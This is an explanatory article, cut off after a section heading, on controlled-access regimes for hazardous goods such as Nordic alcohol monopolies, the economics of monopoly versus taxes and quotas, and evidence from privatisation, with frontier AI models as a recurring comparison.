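# Controlled access to dangerous goods and technologies: state monopolies, sole licensed suppliers and advanced AI

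## What is a controlled-access regime?

A controlled-access regime is a set of rules under which a hazardous good is legal but reaches only permitted users through permitted suppliers. Sweden has one for alcohol. With a few exceptions, the state retailer, Systembolaget, is the only business that may sell wine, spirits or strong beer for takeaway. Many countries have similar regimes for gambling, cannabis, medicines, nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the newest candidate, because the most capable systems can help with attacks on computer networks and might help someone make a biological weapon.

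### The Swedish case

Systembolaget's exclusive right comes from Sweden's Alcohol Act, *Alkohollag* (2010), published in the official statute book, Svensk författningssamling. Parliament has since amended the Act, but two short clauses still establish the monopoly. They require the state to own a company for the retail sale of alcoholic drinks and bar anyone else from doing that company's job. Drinks above 2.25% alcohol by volume count as alcoholic, but food shops can sell beer of up to 3.5%, called *folköl* ("people's beer"), after notifying the municipality. *Nordic alcohol monopolies* (2025), a survey by the World Health Organization's European office, gives 3.5% as the threshold for the whole monopoly. This is a simplification, because only Systembolaget may sell a 3% cider at retail.

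Private firms handle nearly every stage before retail sale. With approval from the tax authorities, they make the drinks, import them and sell them wholesale. Systembolaget may not manufacture or export. It may import only when a customer requests something it does not stock, and it must meet such requests. According to Systembolaget's *For producers*, the company can buy only from Swedish importers or suppliers with tax approval, so a foreign vineyard needs a Swedish partner or its own Swedish company. Bars and restaurants are a separate private trade, licensed to serve alcohol for drinking on the premises.

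People in Sweden can also lawfully buy alcohol from some foreign sellers, despite the exclusive right. In 2019 Systembolaget sued Winefinder, a Danish online wine seller with a Swedish parent company and mainly Swedish customers. The Swedish Supreme Court (2023) ruled for Winefinder. The Act lets anyone aged 20 or over order alcoholic drinks from elsewhere in the European Economic Area for personal use if an independent carrier delivers them. The court found that the legislature had meant this to include orders where the seller arranges the carrier. The seller must be established outside Sweden and do no selling inside it. Winefinder, which had its warehouse and staff in Denmark, met both conditions.

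Since 2025 small producers have also had an exception, which lets them sell each visitor who has paid for a tour or lecture up to three litres of wine, beer or cider and 700 ml of spirits. In 2022, before these sales began, WHO put Systembolaget's share at 83.3% of registered alcohol sales and 70.3% of total consumption, which includes unregistered alcohol.

The shops normally open from 10:00 to 20:00 on weekdays and from 10:00 to 15:00 on Saturdays, and close on Sundays. Customers must be at least 20, although the age limit is 18 for weak beer in a grocery store and for any drink in a bar. Staff must refuse to sell to anyone who is noticeably drunk, or if they have particular reason to think that the buyer will unlawfully supply the drink to somebody else. Regulators of many goods worry about this second problem, which they call diversion. It occurs when a permitted holder passes a controlled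 good to someone without permission.

Sweden may soon relax some of these rules. In December 2026, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told parliament that his new minority government wants longer opening hours, more distance selling and chilled drinks in the shops (Europa Press, *Suecia abre la puerta a vender cerveza fría en su monopolio estatal*). The government has not yet given details.

### From open market to prohibition

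WHO names three ways to govern an alcohol market: licensing, government monopoly and prohibition. For hazardous goods in general, it helps to divide the options more finely, according to who may supply the goods.

The loosest arrangement is a taxed open market, where anyone may sell and the state controls access mainly through the price. Beer in Spain comes close, since supermarkets and food shops routinely stock it. A stricter arrangement, used for Swedish bars, requires every seller to hold a licence, which an authority can attach conditions to or revoke. There may still be thousands of competing sellers. A sole licensed supplier is stricter still, because only one body, often private, may supply the good. Britain's National Litery works this way, with one company at a time holding the licence to run it. Next is a state monopoly, in which a publicly owned body has the exclusive right to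 make, import or sell the good. The strictest arrangement is prohibition, which Finland, Iceland and Norway all tried for alcohol early in the twentieth century and later replaced with their current monopolies.

Controlled access is the middle part of that range, from licensed sellers to state monopoly. It excludes open markets, which have no class of permitted suppliers, and prohibition, under which nobody is permitted to supply.

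A sole licensed supplier and a state monopoly can look much alike to a customer, but they have different owners, so they also differ in who keeps the profit and how the government gives instructions. A government can direct a company it owns, whereas it has to write its requirements into a private company's licence beforehand and then enforce them. In practice the distinction is less clear, because states often govern their own companies by contract too. Sweden's Alcohol Act, for example, requires an agreement between the state and Systembolaget on how the company operates and how the state oversees it.

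The range ranks regimes by who may supply a good, not by how hard the good is to get. A state monopoly can therefore allow easier access than a licensing system with very few licences. Finland's state retailer, Alko, kept its monopoly on stronger drinks this year but became much more convenient. The Finnish parliament passed a law in June 2026 that lets Alko open for as long as the other shops that sell milder drinks. Demokraatti's *Viinanmyynti vapautui viikonlopuiksi* (2026) reported longer Saturday hours at 108 shops from the first weekend of July, and Sunday opening at 35. The Finnish government said the change was meant to improve the monopoly's position in the market.

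A country can also apply different rules to different uses of the same substance. Sweden applies almost every kind of rule on the range to ethanol. Under the 2010 text of the Act, people may brew beer or make wine at home for personal use without permission. A food shop needs only to notify the municipality before it sells weak beer. A restaurant needs a licence to serve wine, and only Systembolaget may sell bottles of it to take home. Home distilling is banned, and nobody may own a still, or even part of one, without an exemption or the right to make spirits.

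### Where the control sits

A regulator can place the control at any point between the maker and the user. The Swedish Act and WHO's survey together provide an example from alcohol for each point.

| Point of control | Example |
|---|---|
| Production | Only approved firms may distil spirits in Sweden. |
| Import | Sweden and Finland each had an import monopoly until they joined the European Union, which made them give it up. |
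| Wholesale | In most Canadian provinces the state monopoly extends to wholesale. |
| Retail | Systembolaget alone sells strong drinks by the bottle. |
| Buyer | Swedish sellers of industrial alcohol may supply only listed kinds of buyer, such as pharmacies, hospitals for medical purposes and universities for scientific ones. |

Control near the top of the supply chain is usually cheaper to run, because there are fewer distilleries than shops and fewer shops than drinkers. But an inspector at a distillery doesn't know who will drink the product. Control at the buyer's end can take account of who the buyer is and what they will use the product for. For example, a seller of industrial alcohol must check that the buyer has a right to it and make sure that they will not use it in a forbidden way. A buyer licence is permission that a buyer must hold before anyone may supply them. An age limit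 is a much weaker version of the same idea, because the seller checks only the customer's age and not the purpose of the purchase.

A regime can also control a good by altering it. Swedish sellers normally have to denature industrial alcohol by adding something that makes it unfit to drink, so that even stolen alcohol is of little use as a drink. The Act requires this only "as far as possible", because the alcohol must still be usable for its intended purpose.

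### Three aims

Regimes with the same legal form can exist for quite different reasons, and people who argue about them often have different reasons in mind.

The oldest reason for a state monopoly is to raise money. Before income tax and general sales taxes, a monopoly on something people craved was among a ruler's best sources of revenue. WHO traces a much-copied tobacco monopoly to Venice in 1659, and describes the Russian *kabaks*, state-controlled taverns, as a major source of income for the tsars. China's domestic cigarette market, which accounts for about a third of all cigarettes sold in the world, is still a state monopoly. A government that depends on revenue from such a monopoly has an incentive to increase sales.

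The Nordic monopolies have a different official purpose, which is to reduce the illness, accidents and violence that come with everyday drinking across a whole population. This aim conflicts directly with the first. Robin Room, a sociologist who has studied alcohol policy for decades, points out in *Government alcohol monopolies as instruments for public health and welfare*, published by the Finnish substance abuse prevention association EHYT, that the heaviest 15% of drinkers typically account for more than half of the alcohol. A seller who needs revenue therefore depends on the customers alcohol harms most. The traditional answer is disinterested management, which means running sales so that the people selling alcohol don't gain from selling more. In the Nordic shops, managers' pay does not depend on how much they sell.

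It is not always obvious from outside whether a monopoly is run mainly to protect public health or to raise money for the state. Room warns in an essay for EHYT that a monopoly is less likely to serve public health if it comes under the finance department. WHO lists Sweden's Systembolaget under the Ministry of Finance, and its Norwegian and Finnish counterparts under health ministries. But Systembolaget's accounts suggest that raising money is not its main aim, since it reports a profit of 331 million kronor on revenue of 39 billion, less than 1%. The state also earns alcohol duty on those sales, but it would do so whoever ran the shops.

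A third aim is to prevent a rare catastrophe, which is why governments control plutonium and the smallpox virus. The total quantity in use hardly matters, as long as none of it ever reaches someone who would use it to kill a great many people.

Regimes meant to limit everyday harm can tolerate more leakage than regimes meant to prevent catastrophe. According to the Swedish Supreme Court, Swedish legislators considered banning distance selling of alcohol but decided against it partly because they presumed it had little effect on public health, since duty and freight made the bottles expensive. WHO takes a similar view of farm sales, whose volumes it considers too small to be a significant threat. This reasoning is sound for alcohol, where a 1% leak does roughly 1% of the harm, but not for plutonium, since a few kilograms are enough for a bomb.

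### How advanced AI came into the comparison

A modern AI model consists of files of numbers called weights. A developer produces the weights by training, a long automatic process that adjusts billions of them until the model responds well to text, images or other inputs. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, so a model can go from frontier to unremarkable within a year without changing.

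Most people who use a frontier model don't have a copy of it. They send requests through a website, an app or their own software, and the developer's computers run the model and return the answers. Structured access means letting people use a model in this way without giving them the weights. The developer keeps a good deal of control because it can check who its customers are, keep records, refuse some requests and close accounts. It can also see how customers use the model, whereas Systembolaget's staff don't learn what happens to a bottle after it leaves the shop.

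Anyone who has a model's weights and enough suitable computers can run the model with nobody watching. They can also train it further, for instance to remove the habit of refusing dangerous requests that the original developer trained into it. This is as if a buyer of denatured alcohol could cheaply remove the additive. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers and small companies benefit greatly from these models because they can study and adapt them without asking permission. But the developer cannot recall the copies, so publishing the weights gives up nearly every point of control in the supply chain after production. Theft of the weights removes most of the same controls over the thief's use of the model.

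AI models are compared with controlled goods such as plutonium and vodka because of what they can do in computer security and biology. A model that can read a large program and find a security flaw is as useful to an intruder as to the people who must repair the program. In biology, a model that can plan an experiment and explain why the last one failed may speed up work on a vaccine, but it could also help someone who wants to make a pathogen spread more easily and has so far lacked the skill. In both fields the damage would be external harm, meaning harm to people other than the buyer and the seller. Those people would have no say in the transaction, and the price would not reflect what they stood to lose.

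Computer crime and engineered epidemics call for controls with different aims. Much computer crime is everyday harm, made up of many intrusions that each do limited damage, so a regime that stopped most of them would be worthwhile even if it missed some. An attack that shut down a power grid would be closer to a catastrophe, and an engineered epidemic would be one. For epidemics, the controls on nuclear material and pathogen laboratories are more relevant precedents than liquor shops. Prohibition is not an easy solution in either field, because the people who defend networks and develop vaccines want the same capabilities. Some developers therefore run trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users AI capabilities that the public does not get.

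## Why might one supplier be safer than many?

Economists usually object to monopolies because monopolies charge too much and sell too little. But if a good harms people other than its buyers and sellers, selling less of it may be an improvement. The textbook remedy for such harm is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which equals the harm each unit does to outsiders. In 1969 the economist James Buchanan pointed out that a monopolist already produces less than a competitive market would, so a tax designed for a competitive market can do damage under monopoly. *Non-Competitive Output Markets* (2023), a chapter of an environmental economics textbook, treats this as a direct challenge to Pigou, because the regulator has to weigh the harm to outsiders against the monopolist's restricted output.

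### A worked example

Suppose demand for a good follows P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold. Each unit costs 20 to make. Competing sellers undercut one another until the price falls to 20, and they sell 80 units. A single profit-seeking seller makes a profit of Q(100 − Q) − 20Q, or 80Q − Q², which is largest when Q is 40. It therefore charges 60 and makes 40 on each unit, or 1,600 in total.

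Suppose that each unit also does 40 of harm to outsiders. Its full cost is then 60, and sales should stop once the next buyer values the good at less than 60. That happens at 40 units, which is what the monopolist sells.

This match is a coincidence. If the harm is 20 a unit, the best output is 60 and the monopolist sells too little. If the harm is 60, the best output is 20 and the monopolist sells twice as much as it should. Society's loss from a wrong output is the difference between each unit's value to buyers and its full cost, added up over the units that sellers wrongly supply or withhold. With these numbers, the loss equals half the square of the error in output.

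| External harm per unit | Best output | Loss under competition (80 units) | Loss under monopoly (40 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 800 |
| 20 | 60 | 200 | 200 |
| 40 | 40 | 800 | 0 |
| 60 | 20 | 1,800 | 200 |

Monopoly does better than competition whenever the harm is above 20, even though it produces exactly the right output only when the harm is 40. A regulator choosing between the two would need to know only that the harm was large. The legal scholar Daniel Hemel (2017), in *Monopoly Power, Political Power, and the Market for Bads*, works through the same example at a tenth of the scale. He similarly argues that the first units of reduction do the most good, so getting the output roughly right matters much more than getting it exactly right. He adds that a competition authority could aim for an output between 40 and 80 by allowing some mergers and blocking others, but if the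 best output is below 40, more market power won't help and the government needs a tax or a limit on quantity.

### Why not just use a tax?

A government can get the same result by letting the sellers compete and taxing them 40 a unit. The price rises to 60, buyers take 40 units, and the government collects the 1,600 that the monopolist would have kept. If the harm is instead 20 or 60 a unit, a tax of the same amount still gives the best output.

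Setting the right tax is harder with a monopolist. When the harm is 40 a unit, the monopolist already produces the right amount, 40 units, without a tax, and a tax of 40 would cut its output to 20. When the harm is 60, the correct tax is only 40. When the harm is 20, the government would have to pay the monopolist 40 a unit to sell more of a harmful good.

Hemel accepts that a tax in a competitive market is better than a monopoly if a government can pass one, but he argues that a monopoly is easier to achieve politically. A new tax generally needs a vote in the legislature. Brewers and drinkers know what they would lose, while most of the people who would benefit don't know who they are, since nobody can tell in advance whom a drunk driver will hit. A merger only needs the competition authority not to block it, and the merging firms will lobby for it.

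In 2016 the US Justice Department made the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev give up the entire US business of SABMiller, a rival it had agreed to buy for $104 billion. The two companies together controlled 70% of the American beer market, and the department wanted to protect competition and prevent higher prices. Hemel contrasts this decision with an official estimate that alcohol cost American society about $2.05 per drink in 2010, of which governments bore about $0.83. *Would Big Tobacco Have Been Better?* examines the 1911 break-up of American Tobacco and also concludes, from a theoretical model, that monopoly can sometimes be the better structure for a harmful industry.

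One weakness of the political argument is that the monopolist keeps the 1,600 and can spend some of it on preventing a tax later. Hemel includes this among eight objections to his proposal, although he still tentatively favours looser enforcement in some circumstances. Another objection is that a seller may be able to charge each customer a different price. In the example, a monopolist that could charge every buyer the most they would pay would sell all 80 units, so the buyers would be poorer and the outsiders no safer.

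Evidence from Connecticut's spirits market also suggests that market power is an inefficient way to reduce drinking. Wholesalers there must post their prices with the state and then hold them for a month. In the four days after posting, a wholesaler may lower a price to match a competitor's but not to undercut it. No wholesaler can gain customers by cutting prices, so in theory several wholesalers selling the same bottle will charge as much as a monopolist would. *The Cost of Curbing Externalities with Market Power* (Conlon and Rao, 2024) uses price and shipment data from 2007 to 2013 to estimate the effects of replacing this rule with a tax on alcohol content. It estimates that the state could cut consumption by at least 10% without leaving consumers worse off overall, and that its revenue from alcohol taxes would roughly triple.

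The one-product example leaves this out because it assumes every unit is the same. A bottle of cheap vodka and a bottle of expensive Scotch can contain equal amounts of alcohol and so do similar harm. But a seller with market power adds the largest markup to the Scotch, because people who want it are less sensitive to price. Some of them switch to cheaper bottles and drink about as much as before. A tax on alcohol content would be the same for both bottles. The estimates assume that wholesalers would compete perfectly without the rule, although adding distribution costs of $1 or $2 a litre made little difference to the effect on welfare. Evidence from Connecticut also somewhat supports Hemel's worry about political power. Its spirits wholesalers spend nearly twice as much on state campaign contributions as those in California, which has more than ten times the population and relatively competitive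 distribution.

### Promotion, inspection and races between sellers

The case for a single supplier doesn't have to depend on price, and people who defend such suppliers usually have other advantages in mind. Systembolaget, for example, makes too little profit to be holding down Swedish drinking with a monopolist's markup.

A public seller has less reason to promote the good. This advantage comes from public ownership, not from being the only seller. A private monopolist in the example would gain 40 from every extra sale, while a competitive seller would gain almost nothing, so the monopolist has more reason to persuade people to consume. Hemel raises the same problem, noting that high profits may lead producers to spend more on increasing consumption or inventing new harmful products. A profit cap could weaken this incentive for a private supplier, while public ownership weakens it only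 if the management is disinterested. Public sellers do sometimes behave differently from profit-seeking ones. Conlon and Rao cite research finding that Pennsylvania's state liquor monopoly has more shops in rural areas and fewer in cities than a profit-maximising firm would choose.

A single supplier can also be easier to inspect. An inspectorate with 200 days of staff time a year can spend 20 days on each of ten sites or 200 days on one, and it can get to know the one site well enough to notice when something changes. This advantage exists only if one supplier means few sites, which is true of a plutonium store but not of a shop chain such as Finland's Alko. Inspectors who deal with only one supplier must also stay willing to criticise it.

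A third advantage is that a sole supplier can't be drawn into a race with competitors to relax standards. Suppose two sellers have 50 customers each and make a profit of 1 on each customer. Both check who their buyers are and why they want the good. Customers find the checks a nuisance, so if one seller drops them, 30 of the other's customers will switch to it.

If one seller keeps the checks, its rival can then go from 50 customers to 80 by dropping them. If one seller has already dropped them, its rival can go from 20 customers to 50 by doing the same. Each seller gains customers by dropping the checks whatever the other does, so both drop them. They end up with 50 customers each, as before, but outsiders face a greater risk. A sole supplier could have kept the checks without losing anyone to a competitor. Sellers can also compete to be first. An AI developer that spends another month testing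 a model gives its competitors another month to release theirs before it.

The argument depends on buyers disliking the precaution, or at least being unwilling to pay for it. That is plausible when the harm falls on other people, but much less so when the buyers themselves are at risk. Airlines, for example, don't win passengers by skipping maintenance. The argument also depends on nobody being able to enforce a common standard. If an authority can make both sellers check their buyers and can catch the one that cheats, it can stop the race and keep both in business. Sole supply is therefore most useful where precautions are hard for outsiders to verify. Even then, a national monopoly ends the race only among sellers that the country can exclude, and some may be beyond its reach, as Winefinder's sales to Swedish customers show.

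### One holder or ten

For a good that could cause a catastrophe, the number of places that could lose it matters more than the quantity sold. If each holder independently has a 2% chance of losing the good in any year, through theft or accident, the chance that none of n holders loses it that year is 0.98ⁿ, and the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 2% for one holder, 9.6% for five and 18.3% for ten. Over ten years, the chance of at least one loss rises to 18.3% for one holder and 86.7% for ten.

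These figures hold only if each holder's risk stays the same however many others there are. That is doubtful for theft, because thieves choose their targets. Suppose instead that the danger comes from ten gangs, each of which attacks one holder a year and succeeds 2% of the time. If there are ten holders and each is attacked by a different gang, the chance of at least one loss in a year is 18.3%. Reducing the ten holders to one does not change that chance, because all ten gangs then attack the same holder.

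The risk of theft depends on the defences and on how attractive the target is. If the single holder can afford better security than ten small ones, and this halves each gang's chance of success to 1%, the yearly risk falls to 9.6%. If the larger prize attracts twenty gangs and the defences are no better, the risk rises to 33.2%. The risk of theft from a single national AI project depends on the same two factors. The original calculation is more reliable for accidents because, unlike thefts, they aren't aimed at a target.

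Having no rival is a separate problem that can also make accidents more likely. Several holders can compare methods, and the staff of one may notice that another has become careless. A sole holder's mistakes can go uncorrected for years. If they raise its yearly risk of an accident from 2% to 20%, it becomes more dangerous than ten holders with a 2% risk each. An outside inspector can catch some of these mistakes, but only with enough access and expertise to recognise them.

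The holders may not be independent either. If all ten use the same faulty lock and a thief learns how to open it, they may all lose the good in the same year. Shared faults reduce the chance of any loss in a given year, but they make the bad years much worse.

Having a single supplier greatly reduces the number of holders of a dangerous good only if customers can use the good without keeping it. A supplier that ships a pathogen to a thousand laboratories creates a thousand more holders, and merging it with its competitors would hardly change the total. Under structured access, customers can use an AI model without holding a copy.

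### Taxes and quotas when the regulator is unsure

A government can also limit the total with a quota and divide it among several licensed suppliers. If the government knows everything about the market, a quota is equivalent to a tax. In the original example, a tax of 40 and a quota of 40 units both lead to 40 units at a price of 60. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman compared the two methods for a government that has to act before it knows the true costs. A tax fixes the price and lets the quantity vary, while a quota fixes the quantity and lets the price vary.

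Suppose demand is stronger than the regulator expected, at P = 120 − Q, and each unit still does 40 of harm. The best output is now 60. Competing sellers who pay a tax of 40 per unit would sell 60. A quota would hold them to 40, at a loss of 200, while an untaxed monopolist would sell 50, at a loss of 50.

But the harm may not be the same for every unit. If 40 units are tolerable and a few more would be disastrous, the tax leads to 20 units too many and the monopolist sells 10 too many. Only the quota keeps the total at 40. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aeroplane flights. Offering a price for flights would attract the cheapest planes, but nobody could be sure how many would come, and too few would mean disaster.

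His general result gives the advantage of a tax over a quota as approximately

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

For a harmful good, the relevant quantity is consumption avoided. The cost of avoiding a unit is what users give up, and C″ measures how steeply that cost rises with each further unit avoided. B″ measures how the benefit of avoiding another unit changes, and is zero or negative. σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost. If every unit does the same harm, B″ is zero and the tax is better. In the example, C″ is 1 and an error of 20 in either direction makes σ² equal to 400, so Δ is 200, the loss the quota caused. If the harm rises sharply beyond some level, B″ is large and negative, and the quota is better. Weitzman adds that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can, so a cautious planner will often prefer a quota.

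This suggests a tax for beer and a strict limit for plutonium. Weitzman also found that the case for a tax is stronger when there are more producers with independent costs, because a tax lets the producers with the lowest costs expand. Fixed quotas hold each producer to the share the regulator guessed.

Letting the licensees trade their quotas may not solve this. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's analysis and finds that fixed quotas may be more efficient than tradable ones if the goods aren't perfect substitutes. This plausibly applies to permits to hold different pathogens, since a trade could make the mix more dangerous without changing the total number of permits.

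A quota shared among five competing licensees limits the total supply as firmly as a single supplier would, and the licensees may notice each other's mistakes. But all five hold the good, and they may compete by relaxing whatever the quota doesn't cover, such as checks on buyers. A tax does even less to control who buys the good. It deters the people who value the good least, and someone planning a mass killing may be willing to pay a great deal.

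## Do state monopolies on alcohol, cannabis and gambling reduce harm?

Alcohol is the best test of these arguments, because governments have ended monopolies at different times and for different drinks, so researchers can compare sales before and after. *Effects of Alcohol Retail Privatization on Excessive Alcohol Consumption and Related Harms* (Hahn, Middleton and colleagues, 2012), written for a series of American public health reviews called the Community Guide, reviews 17 studies of privatisation, which means replacing a state monopoly with private sellers for some or all products. The studies cover 12 separate events between 1950 and 2000, in seven US states, two Canadian provinces and Finland. One further study covers the opposite change, Sweden's return of medium-strength beer to its monopoly in 1977.

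### What happened to sales

Where possible, the reviewers compared the place that privatised with a similar place that did not, using the change in the second place to estimate what would have happened without privatisation. Suppose wine sales per person rise from 10 litres to 15 in a state that privatises, and from 10 to 11 in its neighbour. The estimated effect is (15/10) ÷ (11/10) − 1, or an increase of about 36%.

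Sales of the privatised drink rose by a median of 44.4%. The middle half of the results ranged from 4.5% to 122.5%, so the median is a poor guide to any particular case. Sales of drinks that stayed in the monopoly fell by a median of 2.2%, and the middle half of those results were falls of between 0.1% and 6.6%.

The effect of privatising one drink on total alcohol consumption depends on that drink's share of the total. If wine makes up a tenth of the alcohol people drink, the median 44.4% rise in wine adds 4.4% to the total and the median 2.2% fall in everything else takes off 2.0%, for a net rise of about 2.4%. With those medians, total consumption rises if the privatised drink supplies more than about 5% of the alcohol.

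Two teams also reached different estimates of how privatisation affected alcohol sales in Iowa, which privatised wine in 1985 and spirits in 1987. The first team estimated that wine sales rose by 93%, and the second by 0.5%, which it could not distinguish from zero. For spirits, the estimates were 9.5% and 0.7%. The second team found that sales of both drinks jumped for three years, but the increase faded. Hahn and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the teams used different models and periods, and because the first team counted wine coolers, which are sweet mixtures of wine and fruit juice, as wine.

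Washington State closed its state-run liquor shops in 2012. *The IARC Perspective on the Effects of Alcohol Policies*, a summary of work by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, cites a study in which households' monthly purchases of take-home alcohol rose by 26% after the change. It also cites a 9% rise in alcohol consumption in Poland after the country dissolved its monopoly in 1990. The Polish figure is weaker evidence because it narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance and because Poland was replacing its whole economic system at the time.

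### What happened to harm

There is much less evidence on harm than on sales. Hahn and colleagues found only two qualifying studies that followed deaths or accidents after a privatisation, and neither showed an increase. In Alberta, traffic deaths fell by an estimated 11.3%, but the margin of error ran from a 34% fall to a 19% rise. In Iowa, night-time crashes fell by 1.6% and liver cirrhosis by 5.5%, even though sales of wine and spirits had risen. The Iowa comparison had no control state, and its "before" figure for deaths came from 1985, when wine sales had already changed.

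The reviewers therefore relied on a link between average drinking and heavy drinking. According to one theory they cite, a population with twice the average consumption of another has about four times as many heavy drinkers. Data from several countries support this theory, but it describes differences between whole populations and can mislead if a reform mainly changes what either moderate or heavy drinkers buy. Based on the sales evidence, the independent panel that oversees the Community Guide (CPSTF) advises governments against further privatisation. Its *Alcohol Excessive Consumption*, which sets out that advice, also lists privatisation's effect on binge drinking and alcohol-related harm among the questions that still need research.

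Sweden's experience with beer offers the most direct evidence on harm. In 1965 the government let grocery shops sell beer of about 4.5%, expecting alcohol problems to fall. According to WHO, brewers bought 75% of the available poster space, most grocers did not enforce the age limit of 16, and schools and youth clubs reported heavy drinking among children aged 10 to 15. Consumption of this beer more than doubled. Total alcohol sales in 1965–1977 were 15% higher than in the preceding four years. Parliament then banned grocery shops from selling the beer, and over the next three years sales were 15% lower than in 1965–1977.

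The study in the Community Guide review compared the four years before the reversal with the four years after. Hospital admissions for alcoholism, intoxication and alcoholic psychosis fell in every age group, and by 20% among people aged 10 to 19. Injuries in motor vehicle crashes fell by 14% in three of the four age groups and by 4.4% in the other. But assaults rose by 7% to 15% in three of the four groups. Many of the changes were too small to rule out chance. The fall in admissions among teenagers is the most persuasive result, since theirs was the drinking that had originally alarmed Swedes.

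WHO also compares countries. In Iceland, Norway and Sweden, which have strong monopolies, alcohol consumption and deaths from alcohol are both below the EU average. In Finland, where the monopoly sells a much smaller share of the country's alcohol, harm is close to the average. But WHO's chart shows that alcohol causes a smaller share of deaths in Italy, Greece and the Netherlands, which have no such monopoly, than in any of the Nordic countries. Taxes and drinking habits vary so much between countries that this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of monopolies. The governments of Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden also helped fund WHO's report, which is a reason to check its more sweeping claims against other studies.

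### Finland's recent reforms

The evidence from Finland is newer and more detailed. In January 2018, Finland raised the alcohol limit for drinks sold in grocery shops from 4.7% to 5.5% and let the shops sell mixed drinks made with spirits. About 350 Alko shops had sold these products before. By the end of the year, 5,904 outlets held retail licences.

Recorded alcohol sales per person were only 0.1% lower in 2018 than in 2017. Mäkelä and Norström used monthly data from 2000 to 2021 to separate the effect of the 2018 alcohol law from everything else that changed that year (*Miten vuoden 2018 alkoholilaki vaikutti alkoholin tilastoituun kulutukseen*).

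| Factor | Estimated effect on recorded sales, 2017 to 2018 |
|---|---|
| The new law | +3.5% |
| An unusually warm summer | +1.4% |
| Lower unemployment | +0.3% (not significant) |
| Higher alcohol tax | −3.8% |
| Shops stocking up before the tax rise | −0.9% |
| More alcohol brought in by travellers | −0.2% |

On this account, the law increased sales, but the tax rise hid the increase. However, when Mäkelä and Norström left out the pandemic months, the estimate dropped to 2.5%, and chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about one time in five. They still think a rise of around 3% is quite likely.

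*On the Effects of the 2018 Alcohol Act Reform* (Kosonen, Jysmä and colleagues, 2024) used a different method and found no apparent rise in total consumption. It compared detailed sales data from Finnish grocers and Alko with sales at Sweden's Systembolaget. Finns bought far more of the newly permitted drinks but cut back on others. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because even a careful study could miss an effect of 2% or 3%. Both are far below the 44% in the Community Guide review, partly because that figure covers only the privatised drink, and partly because Finland moved a narrow band of products into shops that already sold weaker versions.

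The rise in deaths is harder to explain. When the Finnish government proposed the law, it predicted that consumption would rise and that alcohol would kill about 150 more people a year. An official evaluation, *Vuonna 2018 voimaan tulleen alkoholilain jälkiarviointi* (2022), reports that deaths rose without the predicted rise in consumption. Deaths from alcohol-related diseases and alcohol poisoning had been falling for a decade, but there were 125 more in 2018 than in 2017, and about 160 more in both 2019 and 2020.

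One possible explanation is that heavy drinkers drank more while others drank less, which would barely show in the average. However, the death figures only compare years, and nobody has modelled them as Mäkelä and Norström modelled sales. The pandemic also affects the 2020 figure. The deaths are a strong reason not to judge a reform by total sales alone, but the figures do not prove that the law caused them.

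Finland went further in June 2024 and allowed grocery shops to sell fermented drinks of up to 8%. Trade magazin's *Alko* reports Alko's own estimate that customers could buy these drinks in twelve times as many places. Total consumption in 2024 still fell by 4.4%, to 8.3 litres of pure alcohol per person aged 15 and over, according to *Alkoholijuomien kulutus 2024* (Keski-Säntti, 2025). Recorded sales fell by another 4.5% in 2025, and strong beer was the only category to grow, according to *On-premise and retail consumption of alcoholic beverages in Finland decreased in 2025* (2026), a release from THL, Finland's public health institute.

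These figures show that a long decline in drinking can continue after liberalisation, but not whether drinking would have fallen faster without it. *From Policy to Politics*, a comparison of Nordic alcohol and gambling policy, notes that Finland also raised taxes on wine and spirits and cut them on beer in 2024. The tax cut, as well as the new shops, may have contributed to the growth in strong beer.

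### What does ownership itself add?

Each of these reforms changed more than who owned the shops. Hahn and colleagues list six things that tend to change with privatisation: the number of outlets, opening hours, the range of products, prices, advertising, and how strictly sellers follow rules such as age limits. A government can regulate most of these without owning the shops. When Sweden returned medium-strength beer to its state monopoly in 1977, the number of places selling it fell from 11,550 to 300. A drop that large would probably have reduced beer drinking regardless of who owned the remaining 300.

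Finland's 1969 reform combined even more changes. Grocery shops and cafés gained the right to sell medium-strength beer, and total consumption rose by 46%. But parliament also let Alko open shops in the countryside, and the number of Alko shops grew by 22%, so part of the rise came from expanding the monopoly. The drinking age fell from 21 to 18 at the same time, and Salokangas, in *The long-term effects of increased alcohol availability on mortality*, links that change to more alcohol-related deaths in later life among people who were 18 or 19 when it happened.

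Most studies in the Community Guide review found that private shops charged more than the state had, perhaps because many small shops cost more to run than a few large ones. Higher prices should have reduced sales, so the extra outlets and longer hours must have more than offset that effect. In Iowa, only 37% of recent liquor buyers had noticed that prices had gone up.

British Columbia comes closest to testing the effect of ownership. From 2003 to 2008, the province kept its government liquor shops but allowed many more private ones to open. Tim Stockwell and colleagues found that sales over those years were higher in local areas where a larger share of the shops was private, even after allowing for the number of shops. This may be because private shops promote alcohol more or stay open longer, but their owners also choose where to open and have good reason to pick areas where people already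 drink more. The Community Guide reviewers treated studies of this type as secondary evidence, which could support a conclusion but not establish one.

Two models estimate what would happen if a Nordic country abolished its alcohol monopoly. One, a 2018 Swedish model described by WHO, projects that consumption would rise 20% if private liquor stores replaced Systembolaget and 31% if grocery shops did. Both replacements are private, so the difference comes entirely from the kind of private seller the state allows.

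The Finnish model in *The public-private decision for alcohol retail systems* projects that alcohol consumption would rise 9% under full privatisation and fall 16% if Finland returned to a system like Sweden's. Shop density accounts for the largest part of both changes, followed by the price of the cheapest alcohol. A government could set both the density and the price by licence. The projections depend on the modellers' assumptions about how many shops would open and what they would charge.

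Ownership probably matters most over time. Private licensees under a strict cap on shops have a reason to lobby for a looser cap, and so do firms that want a licence. A monopoly run without a profit motive has less reason to do so. This argument is plausible, but none of the studies above tests it, and it does not always hold. The Finnish government lengthened Alko's opening hours this year to help the monopoly compete.

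### Purchases across the border

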